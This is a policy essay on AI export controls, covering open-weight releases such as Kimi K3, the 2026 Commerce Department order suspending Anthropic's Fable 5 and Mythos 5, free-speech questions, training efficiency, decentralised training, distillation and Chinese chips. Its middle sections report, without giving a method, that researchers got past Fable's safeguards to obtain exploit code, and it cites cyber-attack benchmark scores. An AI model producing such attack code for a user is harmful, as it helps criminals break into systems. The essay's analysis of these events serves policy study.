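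In computer security the gap was much wider. The UK institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before the weights came out. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports figures from two of the tests. ExploitBench used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. The other test was a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into and cross.

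| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws it used to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal using a closed model has to get past those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap between the models is therefore smaller for a criminal than the gap between their scores in the table. One success in ten may also be enough for someone who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, though the simulated network was weakly defended and a real company might notice the failures. The overall ExploitBench score is uncertain because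 it comes from only 41 tasks.

### The 2025 control on closed weights

The Biden administration's worldwide chip rule of January 2025 also contained the first American export control on model weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the control covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, counting any later training. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, and officials would refuse applications by default except for a list of favoured countries.

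The control applied only to closed weights. Anyone could send published weights anywhere without a licence, though Mondaq warned that this could depend on the developer's release terms. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published model, wherever that model came from. If a company had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, every closed model trained with fewer would have become exempt. Closed models built on published weights were also exempt if the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

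These exemptions applied the old idea of foreign availability to downloads. Cremean (2025) argues in the law journal note *AI Export Controls* that American agencies had kept controls on AI software narrow because broader ones would not work. Oddly, under the exemption, a company might need permission to send its weights to one foreign bank but needed none to give the same weights to the whole world.

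The rule applied broadly to closed weights. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) notes that it covered models that foreigners trained abroad on chips under American control. A Chinese company would have needed an American licence to give its own model to another company in China. It is hard to see how Washington would have detected such a transfer, let alone prevented it.

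The control was never tested in practice. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the threshold, and the control lapsed with the rest of the rule in May 2025.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published 40 draft additions to its list of controlled technologies. It also required exporters to register transfers of these technologies immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^26 operations, two trillion weights and a place among the world's top ten models.

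Kimi K3 is well over the limit on weights but may fall short on operations. At 6 operations for each of the 104 billion weights it uses per token, it would have needed about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as Llama 3.1-405B used. Officials could not withdraw Kimi K3, and even if they stopped Moonshot from publishing the next model's weights, the company could go on selling answers abroad because the draft does not control access over a network.

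### Whether publishing weights is speech

The export rules exempt published software, so an American developer doesn't currently need a constitutional argument to publish weights. Officials wrote that exemption and could narrow it. If they did, a developer would probably invoke the First Amendment, as Bernstein and Junger did for source code.

There is a reasonable case for treating weights as speech. Researchers publish them so that others can study, test and change them, and Gomes reports that Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025. A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing would be a prior restraint, like the one Bernstein challenged. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the exemption for published software reflects First Amendment values.

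But the courts protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and weights are much harder to read. They are closer to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can barely follow. A training program sets the weights automatically, so it is unclear whose ideas they express. The ruling in Junger's case also left the government some room to regulate what code does, and officials could cite the tests of Kimi K3 to justify doing so. A developer could answer that stopping one American release achieves little when similar weights are already available from China.

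A court could also protect the research paper that describes a model and still let officials control the weights. The State Department similarly controlled the export of Karn's diskette but not his textbook, even though readers could type in the code printed in the book. A research paper doesn't contain the weights, so its readers would have to pay to train the model again.

Printing source code as a book, which got PGP out legally, would not work for a large model. At one character per weight and 5,000 characters a page, Kimi K3 would fill 560 million pages, compared with about 6,000 for PGP 5.0. At 30 seconds a page, scanning it would take more than 500 years, and scanning the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B would take five.

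Courts may avoid the question for a long time, partly because a government that fears losing can drop the rule for the person who sues. When Christopher Stagg, a lawyer, challenged the arms-export rules, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2020) found that he didn't need a licence for what he planned to do, so it left the constitutional issue undecided. In a case about files for 3-D printed guns, the government asked a judge to dismiss the claims because the State Department no longer controlled such files (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al*, 2023). Bernstein's case ended in much the same way.

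### The letter of 12 June 2026

The strongest American control on an AI model so far applied to unpublished weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards. Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. The government learned of their report.

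At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

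Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter named a risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Gizmodo notes that the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

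The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It later repeated the work with other models, and every one it tried could produce the same attack code, including Kimi K2.7, a predecessor of Kimi K3, and Anthropic's own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

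Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the result. But if it is right about Kimi K2.7, the order withdrew a capability that foreigners could still get from a Chinese model. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

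### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence, without a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, but never so broadly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers the department relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence in certain countries, and it is a strange basis for this ban, which included employees and customers from Canada.

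The harder legal problem was that nothing had obviously left the country. Rozenshtein considers weights the part of a model that best fits export law, but Anthropic's weights never left its servers. A control on the weights alone would have affected the company's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. To reach customers, the department had to treat a question and its answer as an export of the model. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The dispute over the November 2026 rule on rented chips is partly about the same advice.

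The government could argue that a model's answers indirectly give the model away. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* compares distillation to reverse engineering, in which a programmer laboriously reconstructs source code from object code. But even though object code can be reverse engineered, the export rules don't count giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

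Rozenshtein offers the government a narrower argument, that some individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. That could justify controlling those answers, but the letter restricted all use of the models it named.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers and that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which Congress protects in sanctions law. The company dropped the case after access returned, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so once again no court ruled.

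### The exemptions and the return

Anthropic did not wait for a court either. According to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), it negotiated with the department for eighteen days "outside of public view". On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and allowed its own foreign staff to use the model. Lutnick could change the list at any time. Fable stayed under the original order. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, without an export order.

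On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, citing a new evaluation of the risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos remained limited to approved organisations. Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing. In the 1990s, encryption licensing gave officials similar influence over products.

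Foreigners lost access within hours of the order because Anthropic held the only copy it was offering to the public and had too much to lose by defying the government. It was preparing to sell shares, and investors had valued it at more than $900 billion. Anthropic doubted that the order was fair but complied that evening. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, a user with a 100-megabit connection could have downloaded a file the size of Kimi K3 twice before the order arrived.

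This kind of control is also crude. American businesses lost the models along with everyone else, and allied governments learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. French President Macron warned at the G7 summit that such shutdowns would hurt American AI companies as well as their customers. Foreign customers who want a model that Washington can't switch off can already choose a Chinese one. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, but OpenRouter's users mostly shop around, and many may have chosen Chinese models for their lower prices.

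Government control of a closed model also lasts only as long as the developer keeps the weights secret. A thief who copied Fable's weights would need AI chips to run them, but he could pass the weights to people who have chips, and a letter to Anthropic would not stop those people from running the model.

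## What could free advanced AI from scarce chips

Encryption stopped depending on special hardware because ordinary computers got faster while the work of encrypting a message stayed the same. In AI, the work can shrink, because better training methods reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Developers can also combine machines in different places, or train a model on a stronger model's answers. New chip-makers in China could also weaken American control, but AI would still depend on chips.

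### Falling compute requirements

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed capability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g every year, the time until a smaller computer can do the job is

t = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

where C0 is the compute needed now, C1 is the compute available and ln is the natural logarithm.

Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the chip-year calculation, a server with eight H100s performs about 10^23 FLOP in a year. The compute needed to train an equally good model would have to fall 5,000-fold before that server could do it in a year. If it falls threefold a year, this would take ln(5,000)/ln(3), or about 7.8 years.

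The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which used language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists similar estimates, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that a year of better methods improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by about six. That is the central estimate, and the range is from 1 (no gain) to 50. The paper puts models on a common scale of ability, where multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 units. Better methods add 0.297 units a year with compute held fixed, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

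The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, an AI-safety research institute. For each level of ability, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to show how fast the minimum compute used fell between 2023 and 2025. The median line shows a 16-fold drop per year, and an average weighted toward the lines the author trusted most shows a 60-fold drop.

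Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold. The table shows the formula's result for each rate.

| Yearly gain | Estimate | Years until one eight-chip server could match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues | 7.8 |
| 6 times | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.8 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.7 |
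| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3.1 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2.1 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because people measured different things. MIRI's figures are for catching up, where a developer reproduces an ability that someone else has already shown to be possible. They also include post-training, the later stages where developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which produced much of the recent progress.

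The data are also thin. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and tests become too easy within a few years, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI mentions one line that implied a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Developers may also tune models to well-known tests, which makes small models look better than they are. MIRI's author gives a best guess of about 20-fold for the coming year, with a range from 2 to 200. In the formula, that range gives anything from 12 years down to a year and a half.

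One comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year. The comparison covers only one pair of models and one test, but it makes the estimates in the lower half of the table look more reliable than those in the upper half.

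Epoch AI also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a millionfold improvement, yet the two models are built in fairly similar ways. Better training data probably made much of the difference. Developers now filter text heavily and add large amounts of text generated by other AI models. A small developer can copy a good dataset as easily as a good algorithm, but someone with many chips may have had to produce it first.

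The formula also uses the same g for large and small training runs, though g may differ between them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and by a factor of 26 in runs thirty times larger. Projected to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from better algorithms exceeds 20,000-fold. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that the paper credits to better hardware.

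The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the projection to 10^23 extends five orders of magnitude beyond the data. A PC with a hundredth of an H100's speed performs about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP in a year. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, the formula gives a wait of 14 years before that PC could match Grok 4. If the pattern in the experiments is real, the wait could be much longer, because methods that save a great deal of compute in a huge run may save little in a small one.

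### What efficiency does to a chip limit

Chip controls can limit C1, the compute a buyer has, but have much less effect on g, because methods spread through research papers and employees who change jobs. The 750 or so H100s that a Chinese company can rent abroad without a licence would need 53 years to repeat Grok 4's training with 2025 methods. If the compute required fell threefold a year, a company under the same rental limit could train an equally good model in one year after about 3.6 years of progress. If it fell 16-fold a year, the company could do so after less than a year and a half of progress.

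Buyers outside the controls also gain from better hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with threefold gains in efficiency each year, that cuts the wait for a machine costing as much as the eight-chip server from 7.8 years to 6.3. The paper also warns that AI systems could take over some of the research that produces better methods, which would raise g. Epoch AI is less sure, because methods that help only in large runs have to be tested in large runs.

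The clearest sign of progress would be a model trained from scratch, with disclosed compute, that matches an older frontier model using a small fraction of the operations. Few developers disclose enough to check this, but Marin, a project begun at Stanford University, publishes its code, data and results while training is still under way. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), its largest model has 535 billion weights, uses 23 billion of them per token and will learn from 18 trillion tokens, with pre-training due to end on 1 December 2026. That is about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or one two-hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, closing a 200-fold gap takes 1.9 years; if it improves threefold a year, it takes 4.8 years. Marin's scores will therefore be a fair test of the faster estimates.

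### Training over the internet

Scattered computers are a poor substitute for a data centre mainly because they have to exchange corrections to the model after every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates the delay for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits a second, so each exchange would take about 8 days. Training takes about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would take 5,000 years.

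Decentralised training, which joins machines in many places over ordinary internet links, became practical when researchers found that the machines could communicate far less often. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works like this:

1. Every participant starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the text for many steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each compares its new weights with the ones it started from and sends out the difference.
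4. The participants average these differences, apply the average to the shared model and begin again.

The DiLoCo paper reports that participants could take up to 500 training steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In Epoch AI's example, this cuts the time needed from 5,000 years to 10. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it further, to about 15 months.

Participants can also leave out most of their corrections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided its corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each. Each correction sent took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block. A block therefore needed 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added it to the next round, so small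 corrections still counted eventually. They exchanged corrections once every 30 steps. For a model of 72 billion weights, each upload was about 2 gigabytes instead of 288.

These savings increase the total compute needed. Epoch AI reports that a run split among eight participants needs about 1.5 times as many operations as a run with one participant to reach the same result. If every further eightfold increase in participants multiplies the operations by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need six times the compute of a single data centre.

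The table shows four of the largest runs, with compute calculated at 6 FLOP per weight per token. The last column gives Grok 4's compute divided by each run's.

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Who could take part | Gap to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100s | 8,300 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 1,700 |
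| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight Nvidia B200s | 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly with home graphics cards | 19,000 |

Covenant-72B is the most capable of the four. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens in an ordinary data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 scored 84.3. Lidin and colleagues admit that the comparison is loose because the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B could draw on three more years of improvements in data and methods. Consilience scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

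Training Covenant-72B over the internet replaced the fast links between chips, but ordinary computers could not have taken part. Each participant held the whole model, and training 72 billion weights at 16 bytes each takes more than a terabyte of fast memory. Everyone therefore needed at least eight B200s, which are AI chips for data centres and subject to export control.

### A model trained on home graphics cards

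Pluralis-8B is much closer to what happened with encryption. *Agora* (2026), by Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors trained it over 40 days, joining and leaving as they liked. Most of them used consumer graphics cards. Each held only one slice of the model and passed the results to whoever held the next, so nobody needed enough memory for the whole model.

But the run was tiny. About 19 H100s at 40 percent utilisation could do its 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in 40 days. To repeat Grok 4's training in the same time, Pluralis would need some 6 million contributors, even if a network that size were as efficient as the small one. Officials would find it very hard to control millions of graphics cards that people had bought to play games, so this is the route to watch for a repeat of PGP, though it also has the furthest to go.

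Because each contributor only ever held a slice of the weights, none of them could have leaked the model alone. A network could in principle train a model together and then charge for its use without publishing it, whereas Zimmermann published PGP for free.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because somebody has to supply the machines. At its peak, folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, around $30 billion, could perform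 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and an AI network would have to do the same to grow that large. Covenant-72B's participants already earned rewards for contributions that improved the model.

The firms with the most chips are working on the same methods. Google researchers describe one in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that their model of 12 billion weights, trained across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, matched one trained in a single data centre while using 236 times less bandwidth. A large developer can use this to get round a shortage of electricity in any one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a run that draws 10 gigawatts from a dozen sites thousands of kilometres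 apart. Sites of that size remain easy to find.

If the 20-fold growth continues from Covenant-72B, somebody should finish a training run of about 10^25 FLOP over the internet by the spring of 2027. A large run on home graphics cards would matter more for export control than a larger one on rented B200s. A smaller development could cause trouble sooner, since a company that can train over slow links can split its work among several data centres, each with too few chips to attract attention.

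### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can also cut the compute a developer needs. Ordinary training text gives only one continuation of each sentence, such as "tea" after "she poured herself a cup of". A stronger "teacher" model can supply probabilities for all the possible next words, perhaps 50 percent for tea, 40 for coffee and 5 for water, so the smaller model learns from one example what would otherwise take many. Epoch AI's review of efficiency cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 40 percent fewer weights and 3 percent of the training compute.

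Anyone can train a new model on an open-weight model's output probabilities, because anyone with the weights can compute them. Hosted models usually return only text, but rivals can still train on that, including worked solutions to hard problems. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on another model's outputs as one of three ways for a developer with few chips to keep up, along with inventing better methods and copying other developers' methods.

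In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. If the average answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the answers would total about 200 billion tokens. Training a model like Kimi K3 on all of them once would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is very little for frontier training and as much as one eight-chip server does in 15 months. But 200 billion tokens is only about one percent of the text that Llama 3.1-405B was trained on. The answers could therefore improve a model that already worked well but could hardly have produced one from nothing, so the developer still needs AI chips for pre-training.

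There is disagreement about how much distillation has helped in practice. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to improve Kimi K3. Moonshot says it improved the model by changing its design. The dates make the strongest version of the charge doubtful. Kimi K3 came out about five weeks after Fable, and because of the government's order, the public could use Fable for only about 18 days of that time. That is enough time to collect answers for a last round of training, but not to build a model around them. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for much longer.

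Better evidence of how much distillation helps may come from what happens when a developer loses access to another model's answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026, says that Z.AI has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation at American companies. If that is right, distillation had been saving Z.AI significant time. It also means that the owner of a hosted model can hinder distillation by spotting suspicious customers and cutting them off, which no one could do to the readers of a published cipher.

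Z.AI released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If outside tests confirm this, it would suggest the company can manage without Claude's answers. The timing of the next flagships from Z.AI and Moonshot will be harder to interpret, because both companies also face the new limits on rented chips. A source told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

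Distillation also requires a teacher model, which somebody has to train on a great many chips. Distillation lets followers close much of the gap with fewer chips, but it gives them no obvious way to get ahead. It also makes the efficiency estimates harder to interpret. If some of the fast catch-up that MIRI estimated came from small models learning from large ones, the rate would drop once the large ones became harder to copy. Epoch AI notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

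### Chinese chips

China's chip industry could end American control over the supply of AI chips without making AI any less dependent on them. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000 out of a total of about 2 million. These figures count chips, not computing power, and Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, concedes in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* that Chinese chips are slower than imported ones and that his company can't make enough even for Chinese customers. The chips are good enough for serious training if Meituan's account of its LongCat-2.0 is accurate. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that the company used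 more than 50,000 Chinese chips to train this model of 1.6 trillion weights on 35 trillion tokens, but the weights were not yet available for outsiders to check. The main shortage is memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, and Huawei doesn't reveal who makes the memory it uses. The most important sign of change would be a Chinese firm mass-producing that memory, followed by large sales of Huawei chips abroad, because other countries could then get AI chips without American approval. China's chipmakers would then resemble the foreign cipher-makers of the 1950s more than PGP, because they would be another source of physical goods that can be counted, under Beijing's jurisdiction instead of Washington's.

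### A fixed requirement and a relative advantage

Encryption has a threshold. Once a key is too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility, a longer key or a faster computer makes the message no safer in practice. In the 1990s, a student with a PC and a 128-bit cipher was as well protected against that kind of search as an army with a room full of machines. Once cheap computers could use keys that long, the owners of expensive ones permanently lost their advantage.

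AI developers compete to have the better model, and so far nobody has reached a level beyond which more compute is useless. In this competition, better methods and cheaper hardware have two effects at once, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The "access effect" is that a given level of ability costs less, so more people can reach it. Training a program to identify the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys more ability, which also helps the developers with the largest budgets.

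If the compute requirement fell 5,000-fold, one server could produce Grok 4's equal in a year, but a developer with the chips for 5 × 10^26 FLOP could train a model that would have taken 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP with the old methods. The small developer would match the large one's earlier model, while the large one would still have 5,000 times as much compute. If some methods save more in large runs, as the transformer experiments suggest, the large developer gains more from the same discovery. Pilz and colleagues also expect the gap to widen because large developers have kept many of their methods secret in recent years and bought chips faster than anyone else. Published weights narrow the gap by giving people the abilities of a model from several months earlier that they could never have trained themselves.

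This is the main difference between AI and encryption, and it means that chip controls could keep giving the government that imposes them an advantage long after they had stopped denying its rivals any particular ability. A government that wants its rival's companies to stay behind might be satisfied with that.

The argument fails wherever AI reaches a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, and nobody now gains an edge by using more chips on them. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders who reach a ceiling stop improving, while efficiency gains let everyone else catch up. By contrast, they also describe winner-takes-all contests, such as automated share trading or a lawsuit, in which a tiny lead is worth a great deal. Military uses could be of either kind. A drone that recognises tanks well enough may not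 need to improve, but one that has to outmanoeuvre another drone needs to be better than its opponent.

Developers of general models are behaving as if the ceiling is still far off. The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports* (2026) describes a model of up to 10 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. Reuters could not verify the report, and a company can be wrong about how much size will help. Still, ByteDance knows the efficient methods of its Chinese rivals and has apparently chosen to combine them with scale. If there were a real ceiling, the leading developers would stop enlarging their training runs while they still had chips and electricity to spare, and customers would stop paying extra for the best model.

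### Dangerous uses that need only so much

A relative advantage offers little reassurance about some kinds of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that is good enough, even if a company in California has a better one. For dangers of this kind, the access effect matters most, and AI looks much more like encryption.

Some harmful uses may already have crossed the threshold. Gupta and Reddie argue that military image recognition has. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues the same about campaigns that harm society at large, which it studies using models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Models of that size increasingly run on cheap hardware. Biology may offer examples too. Pilz and colleagues think tools similar to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could be important in making biological weapons. AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, which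 the eight-chip server could perform in nine hours.

Other dangers will appear first in the largest models and then spread. Pilz and colleagues describe a "Capability X" that reaches a large developer first, then medium-sized companies and finally individuals. The formula gives the delay if everyone has to train their own model. At the rates in the table, an ability that first took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would reach owners of a single server two to eight years later. Open-weight releases can shorten the wait to months for anyone able to run the model.

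The interval is useful only if someone can prepare a defence in that time, and a lead in chips may help with that. Anthropic's partners used Mythos to find and fix security flaws before weaker models could exploit them, much as Pilz and colleagues had proposed in 2023. A developer with more chips can also run more copies of a defensive model than an attacker can run of an offensive one. These advantages help little where attack is easier than defence. For example, Pilz and colleagues describe a very good protein model that still can't find a cure for a poison designed with a weaker model. In such cases, chip controls would only delay an attack, and governments would need to restrict something besides chips, such as the materials an attacker needs.

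Evaluators could measure these delays directly. After a frontier model first passes a test of a dangerous skill, they could give the same test every few months to the best models that run on a single server or a laptop, and record how long it is until one passes. The delay would reflect the combined effects of better methods, distillation and published weights, so nobody would need to estimate g.
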